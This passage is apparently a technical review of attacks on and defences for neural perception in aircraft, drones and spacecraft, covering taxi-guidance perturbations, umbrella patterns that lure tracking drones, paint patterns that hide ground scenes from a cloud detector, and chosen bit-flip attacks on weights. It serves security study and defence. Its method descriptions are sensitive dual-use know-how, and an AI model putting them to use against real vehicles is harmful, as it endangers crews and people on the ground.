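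Feedback control can make a perception error more or less serious. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) simulates an aircraft that taxis at 5 metres per second and receives ten steering commands a second. The controller applies 0.74 degrees of rudder in the opposite direction for every metre that the network places the aircraft off the centreline. If the aircraft is on the centreline and one image produces a 5-metre error, the controller applies 3.7 degrees of rudder for a tenth of a second, which turns the aircraft by about 0.37 degrees. The aircraft drifts about 3 centimetres in the next second, and later images correct this. If every image produces the same error, the aircraft moves until the network places it on the centreline, when it is actually 5 metres away.

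*Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) was an early study of attacks on a whole taxi run. Ordinary software reduced each camera image to an 8 by 16 grid of grey values, and a very small network with 32 ReLU units used the grid to estimate the aircraft's position and heading. The simulated Cessna 208B taxied at 5 metres per second, with one image a second.

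Julian and colleagues ran 400 simulations without disturbances in four cloud conditions, with starting positions up to 5 metres off the centreline and headings up to 20 degrees off. After 20 seconds, the aircraft was on average 0.29 metres from the centreline and never more than 1.02 metres.

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely sequence of disturbances that makes the system fail. A search program chooses a disturbance for each image, runs the simulator and receives a score, which is reduced for unlikely disturbances and reduced much more if the run ends without a failure. Over many runs, the program learns which early disturbances make a later failure possible.

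Choosing 128 pixel changes for every image would make this search far too large. Julian and colleagues therefore used Marabou, a neural-network verifier, to find the disturbance that moves the steering command the most for a given maximum change per pixel. This reduced the search to the size of the change and the direction of the steering error. A run counted as a failure if the aircraft went more than 10 metres off the centreline.

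| Maximum change per pixel (scale 0 to 1) | Result with two choices per image |
| --- | --- |
| 0.020 | No failure, always within 5 metres |
| 0.027 | No failure |
| 0.028 | Failure after 26 images |
| 0.035 | Failure after 21 images |
| 0.040 | Failure after 11 images |

At a disturbance strength of 0.035, pushing the aircraft left in every image was not enough to take it off the taxiway. The search found a sequence that turned it right first and then sharply left. When weaker disturbances were also allowed, the search found a sequence that made the aircraft swing back and forth across the centreline until it went over the edge. Testing each image separately would not have revealed either sequence.

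The "most likely" failure depends on Julian and colleagues' assumptions that the size of each disturbance follows a bell-shaped distribution and that the images are independent. Under these assumptions, 11 images with changes of 0.040 are more likely than 26 with changes of 0.028. They did not measure the distribution on a real taxiway, so the result can be used to rank failures but not to estimate a failure rate.

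Much of the later work looked for failures in ordinary conditions instead of using pixel disturbances. In the same year, a team from Boeing and Berkeley tested another taxi network, TaxiNet, in 30-second simulations with varied starting positions and headings. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) computed the set of starting states from which the aircraft would leave the runway. Compared with a perfect position sensor, the network added failures, particularly near the left and right edges. The paper's successor, *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024), also varied the time of day and cloud cover. Evening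 shadows had little effect, but brightly lit runway markings caused failures.

Rober and colleagues again considered an attacker, who knows the network's weights and can change each of the 128 grey values by up to 0.021. In the one attacked run they plot, the unprotected aircraft crosses the runway edge, 10 metres from the centreline. The change is smaller than the 0.028 that Julian and colleagues needed, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the network, controller and image rate all differ.

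### An umbrella and three drones

In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) tested a physical attack on drones that follow a person. The drone's tracking network draws a box around the person, and the drone moves forwards or backwards to keep the box the same size. If a pattern printed on an umbrella makes the tracker halve the box's height, the drone moves to half its original distance, where the person looks twice as tall and the box returns to its original height. The drone stops there with some patterns, but with others, which Xie and colleagues call progressive, the box keeps shrinking as the drone approaches.

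They first attacked four tracking networks whose weights they knew. For safety, an operator carried the drone towards the umbrella by hand until the box regained its original size, starting from seven distances between 6 and 12 metres. The ordinary patterns never brought the drone within 0.5 metres, while the progressive patterns did so every time on both networks in that test. (Xie and colleagues also report a 100% success rate for bringing the drone within the 9-metre range of a net gun, but some of the trials started inside that range.)

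The progressive patterns looked much less effective on separate frames of recorded video, where they scored an average of 53.6% across the four networks. This score is the success rate averaged over many thresholds for how far the box must shrink and how confident the tracker must remain. Partial shrinkage therefore often counts as a failure, even though repeated partial shrinkage is enough to pull the drone in.

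Xie and colleagues then flew three commercial drones, ten times each, without knowing how their tracking software worked.

| Drone | Normal distance | Result in ten flights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 metres | Within 9 metres in six, within 6 metres in three, no crash |
| DJI Neo | About 2 metres | Crash in six |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 metres | Crash in eight |

Ten flights are too few to estimate a crash rate precisely. At 95% confidence, six crashes in ten flights are consistent with a true rate of about 26% to 88%. Zero crashes in ten flights is consistent with a rate of up to 26%, by the formula engineers use for failure-free flight hours.

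Only one of the umbrellas worked on the commercial drones, and its pattern looks rather like a standing person, so a photograph of a person might have some of the same effect. On recorded video, an umbrella with a photograph of the tracked person scored 36.0%. With an unfamiliar person and place, the photograph scored 12.6% and the progressive patterns scored 34.0%, so calculating the patterns did make the attack more effective. The tracking networks mostly worked normally when the person held an ordinary umbrella.

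These drones follow people at up to about 20 metres, but the aircraft detector has to find aircraft much farther away. If its camera image were 4,000 pixels wide and covered a 60-degree view, each pixel would span about 0.8 metres at a distance of 3 kilometres. A light aircraft with an 11-metre wingspan would then be 14 pixels wide, with a fuselage perhaps two pixels high, and a fine pattern on it would blur into a single colour. In an outdoor stop-sign test in *AdROD* (2026), a printed patch also had no effect on the detector until the camera had come close enough, at frame 126.

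Nobody seems to have published a comparable attack on the detection of other aircraft. *AVOIDDS* (Smyers, Katz and colleagues, 2023) provides much of what such an experiment would need, with 72,000 realistic images of other aircraft in varied weather and light and a closed-loop simulator. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (Ghazanfari, Sharifi and colleagues, 2026) lists patches that hide aircraft as an existing threat, next to glare, weather and blur, but its threat table gives no success rate. The distance at which a painted pattern could hide an aircraft remains unknown.

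### Learned control and collision avoidance

Some drones use a neural network to choose their movements. The network is usually trained by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and receives rewards. Its inputs are often a few positions and speeds instead of an image, so an attacker can try to falsify the satellite navigation signals that supply them.

In *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025), a drone flew accurately to its target without an attack but hit an obstacle when given false GPS positions. However, the experiment put no restrictions on the inputs, so the attacker could in effect choose any output. A real navigation system might reject a position that jumps by a large distance between readings.

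*Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) uses gentler spoofing because an attacker would want to avoid setting off such checks. According to the paper, the share of completed missions understates the effect, since a drone may still reach its destination while flying inefficiently or passing closer to an obstacle than its network estimates. Readers comparing these experiments therefore need to check whether "success" means arriving or keeping a safe distance.

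An attacker may also interfere with the commands that leave the network. In *ASGARD* (2026), a combined attack on pitch, roll, thrust and gain destabilized an unprotected drone in the illustrated mission, and it crashed. According to the paper, this attack is difficult to carry out in practice. The crash also reveals little about the network's perception, since corrupted commands could crash a drone with a conventional controller too.

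### Chosen disturbances, noise and weather

Julian and colleagues compared disturbances found with a verifier to random ones of the same maximum size. For each image, they generated 5,000 random disturbances and used the one that changed the steering command the most. At a maximum of 0.035 per pixel, the random disturbances never took the aircraft more than 5 metres off the centreline, while those from the verifier took it more than 10 metres off.

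A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose the steering command depends equally strongly on each of the 128 pixels. An attacker pushes every pixel in the harmful direction, but random changes mostly cancel, so the best of 5,000 uniformly random disturbances has only about a fifth of the attacker's effect. For one of the aircraft detector's tiles, which has 786,432 input values, the best random disturbance would have about a quarter of 1% of the attacker's effect. Random testing therefore becomes a worse substitute for an attack as images get larger.

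Ordinary changes in images can increase a network's error more than an attack does. In *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection*, Li, Angelov and colleagues (2024) found that a network's error was 19.5% on simulated runway images and 26.3% on real ones. Attacks raised the error by only 1.9 percentage points on the simulated images and 2.7 on the real ones. However, the test makes the network look more robust to attack than it is, because its developers had trained it against the same attack methods.

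Experiments on aircraft functions rarely apply weather, blur and attacks to the same network. *AegisBench* (2026), which concerns finding people in search-and-rescue images, mentions an earlier benchmark of both natural and adversarial disturbances on overhead imagery. That benchmark used generic disturbances, so it does not compare an attack on a runway detector with a particular thickness of fog. Such a comparison would also need a common scale, because fog can change every pixel by far more than the limits in these attacks and still leave the runway recognisable.

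### How much access an attacker has

The main objection to many of these experiments is that they give the attacker unrealistic access.

| Experiment | Attacker's knowledge | What the attacker changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lébé and colleagues, runway detection | Weights | Every value in the stored image |
| Julian and colleagues, taxi guidance | Weights | Every grey value after image reduction |
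| Rober and colleagues, taxi guidance | Weights | Every grey value after image reduction |
| Xie and colleagues, own trackers | Weights | The surface of an umbrella |
| Xie and colleagues, commercial drones | Nothing about the tracking software | The surface of an umbrella |

The first three attackers have to write to memory between the camera and the network. An attacker with that access could replace the whole image, or perhaps bypass the network and send a false steering command. Protecting that memory is an ordinary computer security problem, and a more robust network would not solve it.

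An attacker working in the physical world loses much of this power. *ARMOR* (2026), which studies printed patches on car roofs seen from above, notes that such an attacker cannot alter the whole image and is therefore weaker than the usual attacker who has the model's weights. The patch must also work in varying environmental conditions.

An attacker may find it easier to learn the weights than to gain write access. Xie and colleagues suggest that an attacker could buy the same drone and reverse-engineer it. *Meta Policy Switching for Secure UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Airspace* (2025) proposes that an attacker could imitate a drone's learned avoidance behaviour by observing its unencrypted position broadcasts. Copying is not always reliable, though, because attacks made for one model may work poorly on another. Progressive patterns that Xie and colleagues made for one tracker scored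 only 4.0% on average on the others, and non-progressive patterns scored 13.1%.

Some attacks work without a copy of the target model. In *Banshee* (2026), attackers who knew nothing about an industrial drone's tracking software used sound to disturb its stabilised camera mount in flight, making the tracker switch to another target in 60% of attempts. For drones, this weakens the objection that attackers need access to the model, although a small camera mount near a loudspeaker is much more exposed than a camera in an airliner.

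A detector could pass a digital test and fail a physical one, or the reverse, even though the digital attacker has greater access. The digital attacker may change any pixel but only slightly, while the painter may change a few pixels drastically. The painted pattern that was too large for randomized smoothing, for example, has a length of 17.3, far above the limit of 1 in the runway experiment.

Researchers also defend worst-case searches by arguing that they find natural failures. The best evidence comes from Julian and colleagues, who noticed that their search steered the aircraft across the centreline in the gaps between the painted dashes. When they repeated the disturbances from different starting points along the taxiway, the aircraft reached the edge if it crossed between dashes and stayed on the taxiway otherwise. The disturbances also seemed to work by darkening the edge lines, which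 suggests that the network depends on those lines.

A safety engineer can use this result to add training images from the gaps or fit the second camera that Julian and colleagues suggest for the left wing. But it shows a weakness, not yet a natural failure, because in all 400 undisturbed runs the aircraft was within about a metre of the centreline after 20 seconds. For a natural failure, something like worn paint or a reflective puddle would have to have the same effect as the disturbance. That is plausible, but Julian and colleagues left such cases to future work. In the Boeing and Berkeley tests, a simulated tyre mark had a negligible effect on TaxiNet.

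A search over physical conditions is a more direct way to find natural failures. In *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System*, Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues (2023) searched for simulated landings that break requirements they had checked against real flight data. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) varies camera roll and image contrast to test a network that locates the corners of a runway. An engineer can include failures found this way in a reliability calculation, because it is possible to estimate how often an aircraft rolls by 10 degrees on approach, but not how often a pattern of 128 pixel changes chosen by a verifier would occur.

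## Attacks and radiation faults in spacecraft

Almost nobody can reach a spacecraft after launch, either to attack it with a memory stick or to repair it by hand. *Critical Infrastructure Security Goes to Space* (Ellis, Hitaj and colleagues, 2023) compares spacecraft with the remote control systems of pipelines and power grids. Both have little spare computing power and memory, and often run for a decade or more. Operators can send new software to a spacecraft by radio, but slow links limit the size and frequency of updates, and a faulty update can permanently disable the spacecraft.

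A small cloud-detection network with 1.29 million 32-bit weights takes 72 minutes to upload at 9,600 bits per second. If the satellite is within range of its ground station for ten minutes at a time, the operator needs eight passes to upload a replacement, which the developer must first retrain and retest. An attack published in the second year of a mission may therefore still work in the tenth.

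### From training to downlink

An attacker could interfere with a satellite's learned component at six stages.

| Stage | What happens | Possible attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Engineers train the network on the ground | Poisoned images, tampered software, theft of the weights |
| Upload | The weights go on board before launch or by radio | A replaced weights file |
| Storage | Memory holds the weights for years | Overwritten weights or flipped bits |
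| Image capture | The camera sends images over an internal data bus | A pattern in the scene, false sensor signals, images altered on the bus |
| Inference | The processor runs the network | Malware that changes the calculation or drains the battery |
| Downlink | The satellite sends selected images and status data | False or missing data, which may enter the next training set |

Most of these attacks require a break-in, usually on the ground. *Rethinking Satellite Cybersecurity* (Peled, Aizikovich and colleagues, 2023, since revised) describes ground stations as often the most accessible part of a satellite system. In the 2022 attack on Viasat's KA-SAT network, for example, the attackers exploited outdated remote-access equipment. Once on board, an intruder may be able to use a compromised radio or camera to send false messages to other subsystems, because many internal buses have hardly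 any built-in authentication. Attackers can avoid breaking in only by changing the scene or transmitting false signals.

### Actual incidents and simulated intrusions

Peled and colleagues collected more than 200 publicly reported satellite incidents from 1962 to 2026. They know of none in which an attack on machine learning was the confirmed cause. They identify seven machine-learning weaknesses, including false sensor inputs, poisoned updates and compromised ground systems, based on how satellites use machine learning and on attacks against systems on Earth. They call these threats "prospective". As with airliners, the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence of safety, and an operator could easily mistake a successful attack for an ordinary error.

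*Adversarial Machine Learning Threats to Spacecraft* (Thummala, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) sorts the threats by six properties of a mission: its purpose, its limits on power and computing, how and where the model learns, how the spacecraft stores the model, who can send commands, and how much outsiders can learn about the model. For a rocket that lands on a ship, altered markings on the deck matter much more than theft of the training data. For a satellite that trains its own model in orbit, an intruder could raise the number of training passes until the power runs out. These arguments are reasonable, but they do not measure how likely or difficult the attacks are.

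Thummala and colleagues also simulated two attacks with NASA's open-source flight software. The first targeted a program that predicts changes in velocity from sensor data recorded on a Blue Origin suborbital flight. Malware raised the learning rate, the size of each correction during training, to between 0.5 and 0.9 and then retrained the program. Thummala and colleagues call this poisoning, although the malware did not change the training data. The mean squared error reached 8.8 × 10²⁵, a typical error of about 9 trillion units. Even a simple range check would reject such a prediction. Without the malware, only the lowest of four ordinary learning rates, 0.001, gave an error near zero.

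The second simulation used video from the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars and an image classifier that looks for craters. Malware replaced each pixel value with a random number drawn from a Poisson distribution whose mean was the original value. For a pixel with a brightness of 100, this added noise with a standard deviation of 10. The classifier then failed to identify the craters, though Thummala and colleagues give no accuracy figure. The result is more useful as a warning about reliability than as evidence about attacks, because the noise was not designed to deceive the network and a camera that counts photons produces the same kind in poor light.

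In both simulations, the attacker has already broken in. Thummala and colleagues themselves expect that an attacker who can command the spacecraft would tamper with the model directly or delete it, because subtler methods would be unnecessary.

### Painting a cloud on the ground

Du, Law and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks against a Satellite-borne Multispectral Cloud Detector*, studied an attack that needs no access to the satellite. The attacker wants the satellite to discard a clear image as cloudy, for example to hide something on the ground. The researchers rebuilt Phi-Sat-1's cloud detector from its published description and trained it on Sentinel-2 satellite images. Their copy uses three of the 13 available wavelength bands and the original's threshold of 70% cloud, and it classified 95.07% of test images correctly.

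Du and colleagues measured how 80 exterior paints reflect light and calculated how they would look in sunlight. A program then chose a mixture of paints for each pixel of a 100 × 100 pattern. The program used the detector's weights and 2,000 clear scenes, and varied the pattern's position, angle and brightness. The researchers tested the pattern on 400 other scenes that the detector had labelled correctly beforehand.

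| Pattern | Clear scenes still labelled clear |
| --- | --- |
| None | 100% |
| Any colours, whether or not paint can produce them | 3% |
| Mixtures of the 80 paints | 12% |
| Mixtures close to a single paint | 19% |
| Close to a single paint, camouflaged as hills | 28% |
| Close to a single paint, camouflaged as desert | 37% |

The pattern covers only 3.8% of the scene, but each pixel represents 20 metres on the ground, so the attacker would have to paint a square 2 kilometres wide. Du and colleagues point out that airports and solar farms can be larger than that. They tested the pattern only by inserting it into stored images.

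Dividing the paint among smaller patches makes the attack much weaker. The detector labelled 19% of scenes correctly with the single large square. When the paint was divided into four patterns of half the width, with the same total area, the detector labelled 62% correctly if the four were close together and 87% if they were far apart.

Doubling the size of the network helped little, and its accuracy under attack was between 25% and 38%. A version that used all 13 bands kept 96% accuracy, possibly because a paint that resembles cloud in three bands rarely does so in the other ten. The extra bands require more computing on board, and Du and colleagues report that the larger detectors were slightly worse at ordinary cloud detection.

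The operator can also look for this attack in the random sample of rejected images that reliability engineers already need. A place that is labelled cloudy on every pass but looks clear in the sampled images deserves investigation.

### Cars seen from above

In a separate experiment, members of the same group printed their patterns and tried to use them outdoors to hide cars from a YOLO detector whose weights they knew (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*). One design was a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the car's roof, and the other was three strips on the ground around the car, each 3.2 metres long. They filmed a street from a tenth-floor balcony at a height of 40 metres and a car park from a drone at 60 metres.

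The detector assigns each box a confidence score for containing an object. In stored images of the street, the roof sheet reduced this score by 71% on average and the strips by 81%. Outdoors, the roof sheet had the larger effect. For a grey car standing in the sun, the roof sheet cut the score by 75% and the strips by 57%, and for a white car the figures were 71% and 25%. A developer who tested only stored images would have worried more about the strips, even though they were less effective outdoors.

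Some of the effect may have come simply from covering the roof. Sheets with random patterns lowered the score by 29% in stored images of the street and by 51% in those of the car park. Du and colleagues report no outdoor results for random patterns, so it is unclear how much the calculated pattern added there.

The experiment took place far below orbital altitude. In a satellite image with 30-centimetre pixels, the roof sheet would cover about four pixels by three, leaving little room for a pattern. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) still describes overhead detection as a relatively underexplored target for attacks.

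### Approaching another satellite

A spacecraft that docks with a satellite must measure the satellite's distance, direction and orientation, together called its pose. In *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection for Deep Learning based Relative Pose Estimation*, Wang, Aouf and colleagues (2023) trained a network to estimate the pose from one camera image. They generated 32,500 images of 13 simulated approaches to the Jason-1 satellite, from 60 metres away to 10. The average error on test images was 0.49 metres in position and 0.68 degrees in orientation. The test images came from the same approaches as the training images, so these errors are probably lower than they would be on new approaches.

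The attack computes whether raising or lowering each pixel value increases the network's error, then changes every value by the same amount in that direction. In the simulated rendezvous, the network's estimates guided the spacecraft towards a point 10 metres from the satellite, with a tolerance of 1 metre. Wang and colleagues attacked a run of consecutive images, starting at one of six distances between 60 and 10 metres, and counted an attack as successful if the spacecraft missed the target.

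| Change per pixel value (scale 0 to 1) | Misses with 15 attacked images | Misses with 20 attacked images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 0.3 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 0.1 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 6 |
| 0.05 | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 0.01 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

Attacks that began closer to the satellite generally needed fewer images. At a change of 0.05, about 13 brightness steps, ten attacked images were enough to cause a miss when the attack began 10 metres away, but 20 were not enough when it began 60 metres away. A spacecraft that is farther away has more time to correct its course.

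Oddly, the table also shows that a change of 0.1 did less harm than one of 0.05. The attack takes only a single step and may overshoot, or the results may depend on chance if each one comes from a single run. The lack of misses at 0.01 is not good evidence of robustness either, because projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps, might find a more harmful disturbance of that size.

The simulator may also exaggerate the danger. As printed, its formula calculates the spacecraft's next position from the estimated position rather than the true one. If the program follows the formula, a 10-metre error in the estimate instantly moves the simulated spacecraft 10 metres, which thrusters cannot do.

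This attacker has to alter images between the camera and the network. An owner who wants to keep other spacecraft away from a satellite could perhaps paint a pattern on it instead, but Wang and colleagues did not test that.

### Random and chosen bit flips

Radiation can corrupt a network even if its input images are perfect. A charged particle passing through a memory chip can flip a stored bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, an error called a single-event upset. The effect depends heavily on how the computer stores the network's weights. In the usual 32-bit floating-point format, eight of the bits form an exponent. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a weight of 0.5 changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which can dominate the network's later calculations.

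A bit flip can change an 8-bit integer weight far less than a floating-point weight. A stored value of 5 becomes −123 if its highest bit flips, and the network multiplies the result by a small fixed scale. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, compared the two formats on ResNet-18, an ImageNet network. Flipping the highest exponent bit in one randomly chosen floating-point weight made the network useless. With 8-bit weights, 100 random flips reduced its accuracy by less than one percentage point. This result indicates that models with 8-bit weights are less sensitive to random flips, although Peled and colleagues suggest that models with such compressed weights may be more sensitive to bit flips.

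An attacker can do far more damage to the 8-bit network by choosing which bits to flip. Rakin and colleagues' method runs a few hundred sample images through the network and calculates how strongly each bit affects the error. In every layer, it tries flipping the most influential bit, records the new error and restores the bit. It then flips whichever of these bits gave the largest error, and repeats the process.

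| Network | Bits in the weights | Accuracy before | Chosen flips needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 489 million | 56.1% | 17 |
| ResNet-18 | 94 million | 69.5% | 13 |
| ResNet-34 | 174 million | 73.1% | 11 |
| ResNet-50 | 204 million | 75.8% | 11 |

The last column is the median number of flips, over five trials, that brought accuracy below 0.2%. Random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes gives 0.1%.

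If radiation flipped 13 random bits in ResNet-18, the chance of hitting exactly the attacker's 13 would be about 10⁻⁹⁴, so a test with random flips will probably never find that combination. The chance that 13 random flips disable the network may be higher, because other combinations may be just as harmful.

The attacker needs the weights and a way to change particular bits. The best-known way is Rowhammer, in which a program reads certain rows of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. *DeepHammer* (2020) takes into account that only some cells in each memory chip flip this way, each in a certain direction, so the attacker must find harmful flips that those cells allow. On a spacecraft, the attacker would also need to get a program on board. Once it is there, overwriting the weights file might be easier than flipping bits, unless the operating system prevents it.

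### Radiation tests on space hardware

Many small satellites run neural networks on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits an engineer can rearrange after manufacture. Most FPGAs store the description of the circuit in ordinary memory, so a bit flip there changes the circuit itself until the memory is rewritten.

In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) put the chip in a proton beam while it ran a small image classifier without any protection. They delivered 4.29 × 10¹⁰ protons per square centimetre, at energies of 20 to 58 million electronvolts, while monitoring the system. Sometimes the system stopped working, which an operator would notice. At other times it kept running but gave wrong answers. In one event, it gave the same class for 39 inputs in a row at the normal rate,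 although none of the ten test images belonged to that class.

A watchdog timer, which restarts a computer that stops responding, would not have reacted to that event. The aircraft detector's tracker assumes that errors are independent, and the event breaks that assumption, as a painted pattern does. Running a test image with a known answer every minute or so would catch many such faults with little overhead.

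*FPGA-Based Neural Network Accelerators for Space Applications* (2025) found that only 15 of the 47 papers it reviewed discussed radiation, and that only one research group had combined threefold redundancy with regular repair of the memory that stores the circuit description, tested the design in a beam and reported a failure rate. An alternative is a chip that stores its circuit description in flash memory, which largely resists radiation-induced upsets. *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026) used such a chip so that the neutron beam would cause faults in the network's data rather than in the circuit description.

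Beam tests are realistic but rarely show how a fault spread, because engineers can observe few signals inside a chip. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) therefore flips individual storage elements in a simulated accelerator. *Safe-NEureka* (2026), a fault-tolerant accelerator for satellites, was tested with 100,000 simulated faults per scenario, injected one at a time at random places and times. Each fault was classified as causing a wrong result, causing a crash, being corrected or having no effect.

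A reliability engineer can estimate a failure rate by multiplying the share of faults that are harmful by the expected rate of upsets in orbit. But if just one bit among 94 million were fatal, 100,000 random trials would have only about a 0.1% chance of including it, and an attacker with the weights could calculate its location.

### Error correction and redundant computation

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with the data. A common scheme adds 8 check bits to every 64 data bits, so that the memory can correct one flip and detect two. The weights of ResNet-18 fill about 1.46 million such groups. If radiation flips 100 random bits before anyone repairs them, the chance that two fall in the same group is only about 0.3%. Engineers reduce it further by scrubbing, which means reading the whole memory regularly and writing back the corrected values. (A single particle can sometimes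 flip several neighbouring bits, so designers also spread each group across the chip.)

The same memory would correct the attacker's 13 flips if each fell in a different group. But some combinations of three flips in one group look like a single flip of a different bit, so the memory "corrects" the wrong bit. An attacker who can produce such combinations might need about 39 flips instead of 13, which is still a very small share of the total. Rakin and colleagues cite earlier work in which Rowhammer defeated error-correcting memory. Error correction makes the attack harder, but its success rate against radiation does not predict its success rate against an attacker.

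Error correction in memory also misses faults that occur during the calculation. Triple redundancy deals with these by running the calculation three times and taking a majority vote. If each copy independently gives a wrong answer once in 10,000 images, two or more will be wrong on about three images in 100 million. Three copies need roughly three times the circuitry and power. If all three read the same corrupted weights, however, they will give the same wrong answer.

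Retraining the network to tolerate bit flips requires less extra hardware. *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (2025) proposes this for several random flips at once. Rakin and colleagues tried a similar defence against their own attack, training the network with a harmful flip in every batch of images. It did not help, apparently because there were always other vulnerable bits among the 93 million.

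A digital signature on the weights file comes closest to addressing both radiation faults and attacks. The developer signs the file with a secret key on the ground, and the spacecraft checks the signature after upload and at regular intervals. An ordinary checksum would also reveal a random bit flip, but an attacker who can write to the memory could calculate a new checksum for the altered weights.

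| Protection | Random flips in the weights | Chosen flips in the weights | Replaced weights file | Altered image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error-correcting memory with scrubbing | Corrects nearly all | Makes the attack harder | No protection | No protection |
| Three calculations, shared weights | No protection | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| Three calculations, separate weights | Outvotes one bad copy | Attacker must corrupt two copies | No protection if the file goes to all three | No protection |
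| Signature check | Detects at the next check | Detects at the next check | Rejects it unless the attacker has the key | No protection |

A signature on the weights file can only detect a change, so the spacecraft also needs a clean copy of the weights to restore. The signature check must run on a part of the computer that the attacker does not control. The signature will still be valid if someone poisoned the training images before the developer signed the file.

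## Trials of defences and fallback designs

Signing the weights file does not protect a network against misleading images. Developers have tried to counter these by training the network on attacked images, rejecting abnormal images, comparing the network's output with that of another sensor or model, and letting a simpler function take over. Any of these defences can also worsen ordinary operation.

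### Adversarial training

In ordinary training, a program shows the network an image, measures the loss and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Adversarial training attacks the image first. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual recipe for CIFAR-10. The program starts from a small random disturbance and searches for a harmful one with ten steps of projected gradient descent. Each step moves every pixel value by 2/255, and the total change may not exceed 8/255. The program then adjusts the weights using the attacked image. Each training step takes about nine times as much computation as in ordinary training.

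Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 adversarially trained image classifiers with ordinary ones. The table gives averages for three of the four groups.

| Models | Largest change per pixel value | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack | Loss against an ordinary network of similar design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 98 for CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
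| 38 for CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| 30 for ImageNet | 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model correctly classifies 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.28% of attacked ones. Only two models in the comparison are more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 percentage points. Bunzel probably underestimates the loss of accuracy on ImageNet, because the figures for the ordinary networks come from their original training recipes rather than newer, better ones.

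More computing improves robustness only slowly. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 300 million synthetic images and reached 74% accuracy under attack. They predict that this accuracy will level off near 90% however large the network and its training set become. In a small trial, people also disagreed with the original label on roughly 10% of the attacked images, because a change of 8/255 can make a tiny picture of a horse stop looking like one. So some of the remaining error comes from images that no longer match their labels. Paint that completely covers a distant aircraft raises the same difficulty.

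Object detectors also remain vulnerable after adversarial training. According to *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), the RobustDet detector outperforms earlier adversarially trained detectors but still scores at least 20 points lower (out of 100) on attacked images than on unaltered ones. *ARMOR* measures average precision as well as the detector's confidence in real cars, because a detector that became more confident about everything would do well on the confidence measure but raise more false alarms.

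The loss of ordinary accuracy depends on the training method as well as the budget. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) studies networks that locate a camera by matching its image to stored images of known places. Three passes of plain adversarial training lowered the ordinary accuracy of two such networks by 9.5 and 6.9 points. The paper's method lowered it by 4.6 and 4.7 points at its most robust setting, where the networks matched 47.3% and 55.3% of attacked images correctly. Plain training exceeded those percentages only after lowering ordinary accuracy by 14.3 and 13.0 points.

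### Why fog is a problem

Adversarial training makes networks much better at handling some natural disturbances but worse at others. *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022) trained networks with several attack budgets, given below in brightness steps out of 255, and tested them on corrupted images.

| Corruption | Ordinary network | Budget 2 | Budget 8 | Budget 12 |
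| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian noise | 28.4% | 85.4% | 80.6% | 72.5% |
| Motion blur | 59.1% | 81.8% | 75.9% | 68.4% |
| Brightness | 83.1% | 91.8% | 82.1% | 71.7% |
| Fog | 72.4% | 74.4% | 59.1% | 52.5% |
| Low or altered contrast | 55.3% | 58.6% | 42.0% | 38.2% |

A perturbation budget of 2 improves the results in every row. At 8, the usual budget for CIFAR-10, the network performs far better in noise but 13 points worse in fog.

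Differences in attack strength probably explain why earlier papers disagreed about adversarial training. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) found that it could strongly reduce accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images, especially those with fog or changed contrast. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) found that it helped with every type of corruption on CIFAR-10, but used very weak attacks. In the example it analyses, the attacks had a Euclidean length of 0.1, which is less than half a brightness step per value when spread over a CIFAR-10 image.

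A plausible reason for the trouble with fog is that fog reduces contrast. An attacker who can change each pixel's brightness by up to 8 steps can darken one side of an edge and brighten the other, which erases any edge of up to 16 steps. A network trained against this attacker learns not to rely on such faint edges. A distant aircraft in haze may have no stronger ones, so adversarial training could harm the aircraft detector most in conditions where detection is already hardest.

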